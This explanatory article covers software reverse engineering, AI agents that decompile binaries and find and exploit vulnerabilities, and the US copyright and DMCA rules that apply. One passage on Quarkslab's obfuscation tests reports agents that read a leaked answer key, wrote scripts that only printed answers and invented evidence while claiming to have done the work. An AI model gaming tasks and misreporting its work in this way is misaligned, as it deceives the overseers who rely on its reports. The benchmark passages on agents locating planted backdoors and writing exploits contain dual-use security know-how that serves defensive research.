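# Reverse engineering law and AI-assisted security research

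## What is software reverse engineering, and which laws apply to it?

Reverse engineering means working out how a finished product is built or how it behaves by examining the product itself. In software, the product is usually a binary, a program in the machine code that a computer runs, as opposed to the source code that people write. Commercial vendors usually ship the binary and keep the source code private, so an outsider who wants to know what a program does has to start from the machine code. Malware analysts do this daily, as do people hunting for security flaws, engineers maintaining old programs whose source code is missing, and criminals looking for ways to break into systems.

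Software reverse engineering is older than the security industry. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) reports that Maurice Halstead's D-Neliac decompiler turned machine code back into readable text in the 1960s. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) traces the early motive to the need to move programs from one make of computer to another. Two tools shaped current practice: the commercial Hex-Rays Decompiler, released in 2007, and Ghidra, a free toolkit that the US National Security Agency made open source in 2019. AI systems now do a growing share of the work, under laws that developed around people using tools like these.

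### From source code to binary and back

*Unleashing the Power of Generative Model in Recovering Variable Names* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes a short C function, `bmp_create`, that prepares memory for a bitmap image. The function receives a width and a height and stores both as positive numbers. It then calculates the bytes needed for each row of pixels (three per pixel, with the row total rounded up to a multiple of four), reserves memory for the whole image, and returns 0 for success or -1 for failure.

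A compiler translates those few lines into machine code. It checks the text, converts it to an intermediate form, optimises that form and generates instructions, which a linker then joins to the rest of the program. The compiler discards comments and names like `width`, which the processor doesn't need. *Behavioral Containment* (2026) explains that a named field in a data structure becomes a fixed distance in memory, so `height` becomes "four bytes past the start". During optimisation, the compiler may also copy a short function into every place that uses it, or write out the repetitions of a loop one after another, so that a stretch of machine code no longer matches any stretch of source.

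A compiled program can keep some names in a symbol table, a list that matches addresses to names. Vendors commonly delete this table before shipping, which leaves a stripped binary without its function and variable names. The names of functions that the program calls from system libraries usually remain, because the operating system needs them to connect the program to those libraries.

Two kinds of tool work back from machine code. The first, a disassembler, translates each machine instruction into a line of assembly language, a set of short codes for the processor's operations. Many functions open with `PUSH RBP`, `MOV RBP,RSP` and `SUB RSP,0x30`, a sequence that appears in *ASSEMBLAGE-DEEPHISTORY* (2026). These three lines save the calling function's place marker, set a new one and set aside 48 bytes of working memory. The translation is nearly one-for-one and very long. *Augmenting Decompiler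 Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (Chen, Lacomis and colleagues, 2021) points out that stepping through a list takes one line of C, but in assembly it needs separate instructions to keep a counter, increase it and jump back.

Decompilation, the reconstruction of source-like code from a binary, starts from the disassembler's output. Kohli, Lee and colleagues describe the usual steps in *SoK* (2026). The decompiler converts the assembly into an intermediate form, traces how data moves and which instruction can follow which, rebuilds loops and conditions from the jumps, infers the type of each variable, and prints text that resembles C. Ghidra's C-like output will not compile, according to *Extending Source Code Pre-Trained Language Models to Summarise Decompiled Binaries* (2023). Xu and colleagues give this result for `bmp_create`:

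| Step | Source code | Decompiled from the stripped binary |
|---|---|---|
| Name and inputs | `bmp_create(BMP *pb, int w, int h)` | `sub_401580(int64 a1, int a2, int a3)` |
| Store the width | `pb->width = abs(w);` | `*(int *)a1 = abs32(a2);` |
| Store the height | `pb->height = abs(h);` | `*(int *)(a1 + 4) = abs32(a3);` |
| Compute the row length | `pb->stride = ALIGN(pb->width*3,4);` | `*(int *)(a1 + 8) = 4 * (3 * (*(int *)a1 + 1) / 4);` |
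| Reserve memory | `pb->pdata = malloc((size_t)pb->stride * h);` | `*(int64 *)(a1 + 16) = malloc(*(int *)(a1 + 8) * (int64)a3);` |
| Report the outcome | `return pb->pdata ? 0 : -1;` | `if (*(int64 *)(a1 + 16)) result = 0; else result = -1;` |

All the logic is still in the right-hand column, but almost nothing there indicates that the code handles a picture. The function's address has replaced its name. The row-length formula looks different but gives the same answer. Rounding 3*w* up to a multiple of four means dividing 3*w* + 3, which equals 3(*w* + 1), by four, dropping the remainder and multiplying by four.

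Some questions can't be answered from the binary. For example, the row length occupies bytes 8 to 11 of the structure, and the next field starts at byte 16. The four bytes between them might be compiler padding or a field this function never uses. Many different source programs compile to the same machine code, so no decompiler can be guaranteed to recover the original. Shimane and colleagues say the realistic aim is to produce a higher-level version that preserves the program's behaviour. Any names an analyst or AI system adds afterwards are informed guesses.

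The loss matters less for security work than it seems to, because a flaw lies in how the program behaves. For example, `bmp_create` has a small flaw. It stores the absolute value of the height but multiplies by the raw height when it reserves memory. A negative height therefore produces an absurdly large memory request, which the system would normally refuse, so the flaw looks harmless here. The mismatch can be spotted in the decompiled column without the variable names, because `abs32(a3)` is stored while `a3` itself is used in the multiplication.

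### Why defenders and attackers both need it

Malware comes without source code or documentation. *Analysis and Diversion of Duqu's Driver* (2014) describes how analysts reconstructed source code for a driver from Duqu, a piece of espionage malware. The decompiler had labelled nearly every variable in one function as a plain integer, which obscured the function's purpose. Two odd constants in the code, combined bit by bit, produced "PE", the marker of a Windows executable file. The analysts then told the decompiler to treat the data as a Windows file header, and the right field names appeared throughout the function. They repeated this across the driver until they had readable source code that compiled into something very similar to the original.

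Legitimate products raise the same need. Xu and colleagues mention home automation, autopilots and off-the-shelf commercial software, which people have to trust without seeing the source code. Much of this is firmware, the software built into a device, and buyers rarely get any other description of what it does.

Security fixes mostly arrive as binaries. A customer who wants to know whether an update fixes a vulnerability can compare the program before and after it, a technique called patch diffing. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) describes a system that does this for Windows. It extracts the files from before and after a security update, matches their functions, and lists what the update added, changed or removed. A language model then picks out the suspicious changes and traces them back to the flaw.

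An attacker can run the same comparison. Before a fix exists, a flaw is a zero-day, and finding one means searching the whole program. Once the fix is public, the flaw becomes an N-day (researchers often write "1-day"). It is still present on every machine that has not installed the update, and the update shows where to look. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) notes that even critical systems go months or years without installing fixes that are already available. It cites a 2014 measurement by Durumeric and colleagues, which found that 3% of the encrypted sites among the web's top million were still vulnerable to Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, almost two months after it was announced.

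This complicates coordinated disclosure, the usual practice for reporting flaws, in which a researcher tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, says reporting flaws lets vendors repair their products and users protect themselves. But releasing a fix effectively discloses the flaw to anyone who can compare the patched and unpatched versions, however little the vendor writes in the notice.

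Abusabha and Hwang list vulnerability detection, exploitation and patching among the uses of decompiled code. Such work is called dual use because the same steps serve both defenders and attackers. Both obtain the binary, decompile it, find the flaw and build an input that triggers it, and they differ only in what they do next.

### Seven layers of law

No single statute governs reverse engineering. Several bodies of law each cover a different act, and a single project, such as an analyst buying a home router and checking it for flaws, can involve most of them.

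Contract law holds people to terms they have accepted. Someone who clicks "I agree" while setting up software accepts its licence terms, which often forbid reverse engineering. Website terms of service and negotiated non-disclosure agreements can add other restrictions.

When a researcher copies firmware to her laptop, copyright law applies, because it reserves the right to copy a program to its copyright owner, subject to exceptions that vary by country. Decompiling a program nearly always involves copying it, and even running it loads a copy into memory.

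The manufacturer has encrypted the firmware, so she has to break the encryption first. Anti-circumvention law forbids bypassing an access control (a technical lock such as encryption or a signature check) without the copyright owner's permission. Breaking the encryption can be illegal even where copyright law would allow her to copy the firmware.

She finds the company's unpublished protocol inside. Trade secret law governs how people obtain confidential information. According to EFF, taking a product apart is generally a fair way to learn its secrets under US law, but it may not be if doing so breaks a promise of confidentiality.

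Next she tries the flaw on the manufacturer's update server. Computer-crime law, which is what most people mean by "hacking laws", targets access to a system without authorisation, meaning without permission from whoever owns or runs it.

She also writes a script that unlocks the firmware automatically and posts it online. Tool offences penalise people for supplying the means to bypass protections, whoever uses them. In *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research*, which covers US law, Park and Albert (2024) see little legal risk in general-purpose equipment such as soldering irons and hardware debuggers, and more in specialised tools whose main purpose is to defeat protections.

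Finally, she emails her unpublished notes on the router's encryption to a colleague abroad. Export controls restrict the transfer of certain technology across borders, including some cryptographic and security material.

Park and Albert add defamation and wiretapping to their own list. Defamation law applies to what a researcher says about a product, and wiretapping law applies to whose network traffic she captures. Neither applies much to decompiling. The guide also notes that legal risk often comes from the mundane parts of a project, such as copying a file or accepting a licence, rather than the inventive ones. The laws also differ in their consequences. A breach of contract exposes the analyst to a civil claim, in which a private party seeks money or a court order, while a computer crime can lead to prosecution by the state and prison.

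### A copy on the bench, or a system someone else runs

Which laws apply usually depends on whose machine the work touches. An analyst who tests an attack on the router on her own desk is studying a copy she holds offline. If she sends the same attack to the manufacturer's server or to her neighbour's identical router, she is touching a live system that belongs to someone else, and computer-crime law becomes relevant. Park and Albert draw a similar line for the United States: research confined to one's own devices and tests of an attack in artificial conditions generally fall outside the federal anti-hacking statute, but running the attack in a way that affects live systems or people may not.

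Much serious work can be done offline. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues distinguish static analysis, which examines code without running it, from dynamic analysis, which examines a program as it runs. Both are possible on a disconnected machine. *Patch2Vuln* (2026) uses only local binaries for its patch analysis, with no live target. Even a full attack can be confined to a lab. Wijayadi and colleagues had AI agents break into a "victim" service that the researchers ran on an isolated network.

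Working offline removes one layer of law but leaves the others in place. The licence still binds the analyst, and laws against circumventing encryption still apply. The boundary between offline and online is also not always clear. An alarm system may be in a customer's home while half of its functions run on the provider's servers. The person holding a device may have it only on loan, so her permission to test it may carry less legal weight than it appears to. A purely online service has no offline copy to study, so an outsider can test it only on the live system.

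### Vendors, independent researchers and attackers

Three groups do this work from very different legal positions, and vendors have the easiest one. A vendor owns the copyright in its own code, already has the source, and can authorise anyone to examine it, so a security firm it hires starts with written permission that settles most of the questions above. The exceptions are components the vendor licensed from others and systems that belong to its customers.

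Independent researchers, including academics, hobbyists and freelance bug hunters, usually have the product but lack permission to reverse engineer it. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) reports on interviews with dozens of researchers in the United States and Britain. Participants named contract law far more often than any other source of legal risk, followed by the US computer-crime and anti-circumvention statutes. The study is qualitative, so this ranking reflects what worries researchers rather than how often they are sued.

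Attackers have the same binaries and decompilers. They already intend to break the law when they attack, so a licence clause against reverse engineering is unlikely to stop them. One of the researchers told Pisaniello and colleagues that a real adversary does not hold back because the terms of service prohibit something.

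## What can AI do with a compiled program?

A decompiler outputs text that a large language model can read, so a general-purpose model can help with reverse engineering even if nobody trained it for the job. A plain chatbot can only respond to code that someone pastes into it. Most current research instead uses agents, which connect a model to tools in a loop. The model outputs a command, such as one to decompile the function at a certain address. A tool runs the command and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next command. The loop ends when the model gives an answer or reaches its limit on steps, time or money.

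### How an agent works through a binary

A model usually starts with names. Given the stripped version of `bmp_create`, it can recognise the rounding to a multiple of four, guess that the code prepares an image, and replace `sub_401580` with a descriptive name. The decompiler then shows that name wherever other functions call this one, which makes them easier to read too. The model can guess types in a similar way. If the code keeps reading numbers from bytes 0, 4 and 8 of the same block of memory, the model can propose a structure with a width, a height and a row length.

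A large program doesn't fit into a model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, so the agent also has to summarise as it goes. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) describes SLYP, an agent for commercial Windows software that saves its findings about each function to files and reads them back when the window fills up. All this reading uses many tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) mentions a study of 104 binaries in which each model used between 100 and 500 million tokens.

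The next step is to form a hypothesis about a flaw. Lee and colleagues give the example of a known bug in a Windows printing service. One function reads the address of a block of memory from a shared field, frees the block, reserves a new one, stores the new address and copies data in. The service handles several requests at once without a lock to keep them apart, so one request can free memory that another is about to write to. The function contains no visible mistake, so a model can find the problem only by combining the decompiled code with knowledge of how Windows schedules such requests.

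The hypothesis may be wrong, so SLYP tests it. The model writes a small program that should trigger the flaw, runs it on a virtual Windows machine with a debugger attached, and uses any error to revise it. SLYP accepts the flaw only if the target crashes and the crash traces back to the suspected code. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system for stripped binaries that also adds a check at the start. Its model may base claims only on paths that conventional analysis has already traced from an input to a dangerous operation.

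The ability to run tests made the largest difference in Lee and colleagues' results. Their benchmark had 20 Windows components with 64 vulnerable functions. SLYP found all 64, while the general coding agents Codex and Claude Code, with only basic tools for reading binaries, found 61 and 49. A conventional analyser found at most 35. On 40 cases that required a confirmed crash, the two general agents scored zero and SLYP scored up to 27. Giving the general agents a way to compile and run test programs raised their scores to between 11 and 14.

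The perfect score on discovery is measured against a list of 64 flaws that the three agents found and a person could confirm, or that other researchers reported. Nobody knows how many flaws everyone missed. SLYP also used the debugging symbols that Microsoft publishes for Windows, which restore many function names. Still, it found 39 previously unknown flaws in Windows. Microsoft paid $203,000 in rewards for the work, and 23 of the flaws now have CVE numbers, the public identifiers for vulnerabilities.

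### How much a model helps a human analyst

To measure how much this kind of help benefits people, Basque and colleagues first surveyed 153 practitioners who had used language models for reverse engineering. About two thirds called the models occasionally beneficial, a quarter called them highly advantageous and 7% found them unhelpful. Most respondents (64%) used them to summarise functions, while 17% used them to look for vulnerabilities.

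The researchers then observed 48 of these people, 24 self-described novices and 24 experts, for more than 109 hours in total. Each participant analysed two programs built for the study, a server with its own network protocol and an encrypted file manager. Both had 26 functions and fewer than 500 lines of code. Participants could use a model, through a plugin, on one of the two programs, chosen at random. They then explained in writing how to get at a protected file, and two graders scored the explanations from 0 to 8. The "understanding rate" was the score divided by the minutes spent.

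With a model, the novices' average rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute, a gain of about 98% when calculated from the unrounded rates. Their rate was then statistically indistinguishable from the experts'. The experts gained almost nothing. With 24 people in each group, the comparison could have missed a real difference between novices and experts. A rate can also rise because people finish sooner, not because they understand more.

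The experts' flat average combines two opposite effects. Experts with a model worked up to 2.4 times faster on standard algorithms such as Base64 decoding, but took more than three times as long on two functions with custom logic. The models named standard algorithms correctly 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people, but were not significantly better on other functions. The models did worse on long functions. The best performers asked about each function once or twice, early on, and then moved on.

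Asking a model to find vulnerabilities did harm. Three participants reported a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory) that didn't exist, because a model had suggested it, and they spent more than double the usual time on the functions involved. People who asked for this more often tended to score lower. Experts with a model ended up with 84 recovered names, types and comments per program, compared with 54 for experts without one, but only the ones people wrote were linked to better understanding. Basque and colleagues suspect that choosing a name forces an analyst to commit to a theory of what the function does.

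The paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, according to the record for Basque and colleagues at the research institute EURECOM, but the study has substantial limits. Participants could use only static analysis and rated their own expertise, and the two programs were small and had no obfuscation. The experiment ran in 2024 and 2025 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models of that generation, mostly through preset requests about one function at a time. Newer models that run tools by themselves are more capable, so the study's negative assessment of AI as a bug finder is out of date, although invented flaws remained a problem in later tests.

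### Hidden backdoors and puzzle programs

*We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, February 2026) introduces BinaryAudit, a benchmark in which AI agents work alone. The researchers added backdoors, which give an attacker secret access, to open-source network programs and compiled them. Each agent got the binary and tools such as Ghidra, and had to decide whether the binary contained a backdoor and, in most tasks, give the address of the backdoored function.

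Claude Opus 4.5 found a backdoor in a web server within five minutes. It searched the program's text for suspicious words and found nothing, so it listed the system functions that each of the server's 26 libraries used. One library could run shell commands, and the agent traced that ability to a function that executed whatever arrived in an undocumented web header. The job was easier because the function's name was still readable in the library and included the words "check debug header".

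The stronger Opus 4.6 missed a cruder backdoor in dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses. It reached the right function and found the call that runs a shell command, but attributed it to dnsmasq's legitimate scripting feature. It never checked the source of the command, which was a packet sent by a client.

Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 49%. The models raised false alarms on clean programs 28% of the time. If one program in a thousand had a backdoor, a scanner with those two rates would raise about 570 false alarms for every backdoor it found. Grabowski and colleagues say the false alarm rate must be below 0.001% for practical malware detection.

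Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* lists the benchmark's running results, including those for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The newest entries date from early 2026.

| Model | Weights | Backdoors located |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex, extra-high effort | Closed | 46% |
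| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | Open | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 12% |

GPT-5.2 Codex scored only 9% without the extra-high effort setting. With that setting, it raised no false alarms. The 28% average is therefore a poor measure of what a well-configured system can do.

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined where AI agents get stuck by testing nine models on 88 puzzles from hacking contests, in which a binary conceals a secret string. Opus 4.7 did best, solving 62% of the puzzles overall, with 93% on an easy set and 48% on a harder one. On hard puzzles, the agents generally managed the mechanical steps, such as disassembling the program and mapping its structure, but stalled when they had to work out what the algorithm did and which conditions a valid input must meet. More budget, more rounds or an instruction to keep going rescued only 10% to 15% of the failed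 runs in which the researchers tried them. Of the successes, 70% came within two minutes.

The easy set probably overstates the models' ability. Some models could recite its answers from the puzzle description without seeing the binary, which suggests that published solutions were in their training data. There was very little of this on the harder set. The newest models in the study, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, are no longer the best available.

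### Mythos Preview and closed-source software

In April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported much stronger results in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model that the company at first gave only to selected partners. The team had it reconstruct plausible source code from a closed-source, stripped binary. They then gave the model both the reconstruction and the original binary and asked it to find vulnerabilities. Because a reconstruction can contain wrong guesses, they told the model to check its claims against the binary. They repeated this process many times for each target.

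Carlini and colleagues say this turned up flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. Some would let an attacker crash servers remotely. Others, in phone firmware, gave full control of a smartphone, and chains of flaws on desktop systems let an ordinary user gain higher privileges. The team did all the work offline and followed the rules of each vendor's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. No vendor had released a fix by then, so Anthropic withheld the details. It published cryptographic hashes for at least two of the findings so that it can later prove it already held the reports.

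In a test from the same account, the team gave the model 100 N-days, all known memory flaws in Linux from 2024 and 2025, and asked which ones an attacker could exploit. It picked 40, and more than half of its attempts to write a working exploit succeeded. Linux is open source, so the test measured exploit writing and involved no reverse engineering.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to closed-source code in June, using 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The model had to work from patched binaries, decompiler output and public vulnerability information, according to Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours*. SecurityWeek reports that Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the 21 flaws, and that the first crash took 31 minutes. Opus 4.8 crashed it with 15,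 and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 with 13 each. For eight flaws, Mythos Preview also built exploits that gave higher privileges, all within 18 hours.

The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast* overstates the result by counting all 18 crashes as exploits. It also reports that Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the bugs. The remaining bugs are too few to account for all eight exploits, so at least one exploit used one of those 14.

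These times matter because patches spread slowly. SecurityWeek, citing Anthropic, says a Windows update typically takes seven days to reach 90% of the devices an organisation manages, and forced restarts come only on day 11. Attackers used to need longer. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit.

Little public information is available so far about the flaws reported in April in closed-source products. Anthropic's (2026) vulnerability dashboard listed 5,087 reports to 680 projects on 2 November, but it covers only open-source software and doesn't show what became of the browser, operating-system and phone findings. The Windows kernel tests and the CVE numbers from Lee and colleagues' work are therefore firmer evidence about closed-source code than the April list.

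Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argued that nobody could tell whether Anthropic's examples were representative without knowing how many false alarms the model produces. The dashboard partly answers this criticism, as it shows that outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed from Anthropic's models. However, the firms reviewed only some of the 37,966 candidates, starting with severe ones, and the agents that found them could read the source code. The rate could be quite different for unfiltered findings in closed-source binaries.

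### Obfuscation and secrecy

Vendors who don't want outsiders to read their binaries often obfuscate them, rewriting the code so that it does the same thing but is much harder to follow. A tool can, for instance, replace a simple sum with a long equivalent formula, or break a function into fragments that run in a confusing order. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* says agents are likely to fail on such code and that many studies leave it out. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) found that a model's reasoning ability and task-specific training matter more than its size, so a small specialised model may do better than a large general one.

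Quarkslab, a security company that develops code protection, tested AI agents on protected programs in 2026 after a customer announced that AI had made obfuscation obsolete. The company hid text strings in small programs, protected them in various ways, and asked Claude Code to recover the strings. The programs were built for a different type of processor from the one in the agent's machine, so the agent couldn't simply run them and read the output.

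The agents never untangled a protected function, because they could recover the hidden data without understanding the protection around it. They found the encrypted data and the code that decoded it, then copied that code into a script and ran it. If this looked too laborious, they emulated the program instead. Obfuscation may still work by raising an attacker's costs, as Quarkslab concludes, but recovering strings from protected code took about 45 minutes on average at the time of the tests.

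In several of Quarkslab's experiments, agents took shortcuts or made up evidence. In one, the researchers had left the answer key in the agent's workspace. The agent read it, returned the right strings and described a decryption it had never performed. In another, an agent was supposed to work out how an Android app authenticated itself to a server. It found that the server was running on the same computer and read the secret from there. Some agents delivered scripts that supposedly emulated the program but just printed the answer. Others mistook the protective code for spyware and invented evidence to support this. The reports sounded equally confident whether or not the agent had done the work.

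Quarkslab describes this as a first exploratory round and gives no success rates. It now recommends tying a program's secrets to the device it runs on. An emulator then produces a plausible wrong answer instead of an error, and an agent has trouble detecting that.

Security products depend on secrecy too. *The Defensive Stack is Exposed* (Elze, 2026) reports that the consultancy TrustedSec used language models to study five commercial endpoint products, which watch a company's computers for attacks. Work that used to take skilled reverse engineers weeks took days. The models mapped each product, summarised its parts and compared versions, while a person checked the results and made the judgement calls.

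These products have to decide immediately whether a file is malicious, so at least part of their detection logic is stored on the customer's machine. Elze says some vendors ship hundreds of behavioural rules that become readable after a single decryption step. Lists of the folders and programs that a product ignores are often readable too, and an attacker can use them to choose the least-monitored route. The article names no products and gives no measurements, so the weeks-to-days figure is a practitioner's estimate, though it matches the direction of the Windows results.

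Elze acknowledges that vendors have a technical advantage, since they can run the same models on their own products with access to the source code. But an attacker can use a finding within days, while a vendor needs weeks or months to test a fix and get it to every customer.

### What has become cheap, and what still needs an expert

A first reading of an unfamiliar binary now costs very little. According to Quesma's *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.5*, 99 runs of that model on the benchmark cost $204.88, about two dollars each, and averaged 27 minutes. Turning a patch into an attack costs more, but still little for a working exploit. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) puts the eight Windows exploits at about $15,700 in model usage, or roughly $2,000 each, excluding the researchers' time and equipment. The work also takes less skill than it used to. Carlini and colleagues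 say Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for a serious flaw in the evening and had a working exploit by morning.

Progress has been fastest where a machine can check the answer. A crash can confirm a memory flaw, so an agent can keep trying until it causes one. A logic flaw, such as a login check that someone can skip, causes no crash because the program is running as written. Carlini and colleagues say Mythos Preview finds logic flaws too, but that they have no similarly near-perfect way to confirm them. A person has to decide what the program was supposed to do. With a closed-source product, that often means inferring the vendor's intentions from the binary.

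Anthropic says the bottleneck is now the human capacity to sort and report flaws and to design and deploy fixes. Its dashboard lists patches for only 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws, about 12%. Attackers can skip nearly all of that work because they need only one working exploit.

Experts probably matter most for unusual software. Schneier on Security points out that models do best on software like that in their training data, such as major browsers and the Linux kernel, and may do worse on industrial control systems and medical device firmware. Few of the tests so far have included such software.

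## When does US copyright law allow decompiling and breaking software locks?

Under US copyright law, a researcher who buys a router may copy and decompile its firmware to look for flaws if doing so is fair use, the doctrine that permits some uses of a copyrighted work without the owner's consent. Courts have usually sided with reverse engineers on copying. If the manufacturer has put a lock on the firmware, whether she may break it depends on separate and stricter rules, which Congress wrote in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998.

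### Is the copying fair use?

Copyright protects the way a programmer wrote a program, but not the ideas, methods and functions in it. Anyone can read the ideas in a book, but to read those in a binary, someone has to disassemble the code, which involves copying it. If every such copy infringed, a vendor could use copyright to hide the parts of a program that copyright doesn't protect.

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, dealt with this problem in *Sega v. Accolade* (1992). Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console without a licence. Its engineers bought a console and three Sega cartridges, disassembled the games and compared the printouts to find what all three needed to run. They described these requirements in a manual that contained no Sega code, and Accolade used the manual to write its own games.

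The court held that copying during the analysis could infringe even if hardly any Sega code reached the final product. It then excused the copying after weighing the four fair use factors in the Copyright Act:

- **Purpose of the use.** Accolade was a business, but it copied the code to learn how to make compatible games, and the public got more games as a result.
- **Nature of the work.** The programs contained functional elements that nobody could examine without copying, so they deserved less protection than a novel would.
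- **Amount copied.** Accolade copied entire programs. This counted against it, but only slightly, because so little ended up in its games.
- **Effect on the market.** Sega might lose some sales, but to a rival's original games and not to copies of its own.

Under the resulting rule, disassembly is fair use if it is the only way to reach a program's unprotected ideas and functions and the person has a legitimate reason for seeking them. The person must also have a legitimate copy. In *Atari Games v. Nintendo*, also from 1992, the Federal Circuit accepted that reverse engineering can be fair use but ruled against Atari, which had obtained Nintendo's source code from the Copyright Office by falsely claiming that it needed the code for a lawsuit. A researcher working from leaked firmware could face the same objection.

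*Sony v. Connectix* (2000) extended the rule to watching a program run. Connectix made software that let people play PlayStation games on a Mac. Its engineers copied the console's built-in control program, ran it repeatedly in a simulated environment to see how it behaved, and disassembled parts of it. Sony objected that they had made more copies than they needed. The Ninth Circuit replied that only the method had to be necessary, not each copy, since otherwise engineers would have to choose a slower, harder method just to make fewer copies. This reasoning supports using an AI agent that decompiles and reruns the same binary hundreds of times.

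The Supreme Court has never ruled on decompilation. The closest it has come is *Google v. Oracle* (2021), which concerned roughly 11,500 lines of Java code that Google copied into Android so that programmers could use commands they already knew. The lines were public, so Google didn't need to decompile anything. The Court assumed that copyright covered them and held, by six votes to two, that copying them was fair use. It reasoned that the lines were functional, that Google took only what it needed to let programmers use their skills on a new platform, and that enforcing the copyright would limit future creativity. The decision supports the older cases by analogy, especially their view that functional code gets thinner protection.

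In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court made fair use harder to establish when the new use serves much the same purpose as the original. This probably affects security researchers less than artists, because a researcher copies a router's firmware to find flaws in it, while the vendor sells it to run the router.

### What *Apple v. Corellium* adds

Unlike those cases, *Apple v. Corellium* involved security research. Corellium sells virtual iPhones, simulated devices that run Apple's iOS operating system on ordinary computers. A customer can pause the system, inspect running processes, change the core of the operating system and return to an earlier state, none of which a normal iPhone allows. Apple sued Corellium for copyright infringement in 2019.

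A federal judge in Florida ruled for Corellium on fair use in December 2020, and the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit agreed in 2023 about the company's copying of iOS itself. The appeals court said the product helped scientific progress by allowing research into an important operating system, and that its additional features made it more than a repackaged iPhone. Copying all of iOS was acceptable because researchers need the whole system to study it. Apple had also argued that Corellium acted in bad faith, partly because it didn't make customers report to Apple any bugs they found, but the trial judge rejected that argument.

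The decision is the best authority so far for commercial research tools, though the Eleventh Circuit didn't publish the opinion as precedent, so later courts can follow it but don't have to. The court also sent back to the trial court the questions of whether Corellium had helped its customers infringe and whether it could copy Apple's icons and wallpapers. The two companies later settled.

The case also shows that a fair use victory does little for someone accused of breaking a software lock. The trial judge dismissed Apple's copyright claim but not its claim that Corellium had bypassed the protections on iOS, and wrote that fair use did not absolve Corellium of possible liability for circumvention. The companies settled the circumvention claim in 2021, before a trial.

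On 1 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled that using copyrighted programs and data to repair medical devices is fair use, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software*. Like repairers, security researchers want to know how a machine works and don't sell a substitute for the software inside it.

A bug hunter who bought her router, decompiles an unlocked binary and publishes a description of the flaw therefore has a strong copyright position. Her position is weaker if she also publishes long stretches of the decompiled code, because that is a separate copy and much harder to justify. Fair use is a defence that courts judge case by case, so even a researcher whose use is fair may have to pay for a lawsuit to establish that.

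### What counts as breaking a lock

Under section 1201(a)(1) of the Copyright Act, nobody may "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Circumventing means decrypting, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing such a measure without the copyright owner's authority. A measure "effectively controls access" if, in normal operation, a user can reach the work only with information or a process that the owner has authorised. Encrypting firmware with a secret key is an obvious example.

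An ordinary binary has no such lock. Anyone can open the file, so decompiling it raises only the fair use question. Obfuscated code is harder to classify. If a tool has only tangled the instructions, anyone can still read them without a key, which is a good argument that there is no access control. But some protected programs are stored encrypted and decrypt themselves as they start, and a vendor could plausibly call that encryption a lock.

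A lock also has to control access to the code for the law to protect it. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), the printer maker Lexmark complained that a rival's chip imitated the exchange by which a toner cartridge identified itself to the printer. The Sixth Circuit noted that any buyer could read the printer's program from its memory. The exchange controlled whether the printer worked, but not access to the code, and the court compared it to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock. A researcher might use the same argument if a manufacturer encrypts its updates but leaves the same firmware readable on the device.

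Courts disagree about whether breaking a software lock is illegal when it doesn't lead to copyright infringement. The Federal Circuit, in a 2004 case about garage door openers, required a reasonable connection between breaking the lock and infringement. The Ninth Circuit rejected that requirement in 2010, in a case about software that played *World of Warcraft* automatically. Researchers in the Ninth Circuit, which includes much of the American technology industry, therefore can't assume that decrypting software is legal just because copying it is.

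A copyright owner can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving its losses. Wilful circumvention for commercial advantage or private financial gain is a crime, punishable for a first offence by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $500,000.

### Three exceptions in the statute

Congress included several permanent exceptions. Three look relevant to security work, but each has conditions that exclude much independent bug hunting.

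Section 1201(f) covers interoperability, the ability of programs to exchange information and use it. Someone with a lawful right to use a program may circumvent a lock on a particular portion of it for the "sole purpose" of identifying the elements that an independently created program needs to work with it. Those elements must not already be readily available to that person, and the analysis must not infringe copyright. The exception would fit Accolade's situation if Sega had encrypted its cartridges. Someone looking for a buffer overflow is usually not writing a compatible product and is interested in parts of the program that no other program should depend on, so the exception doesn't fit that work.

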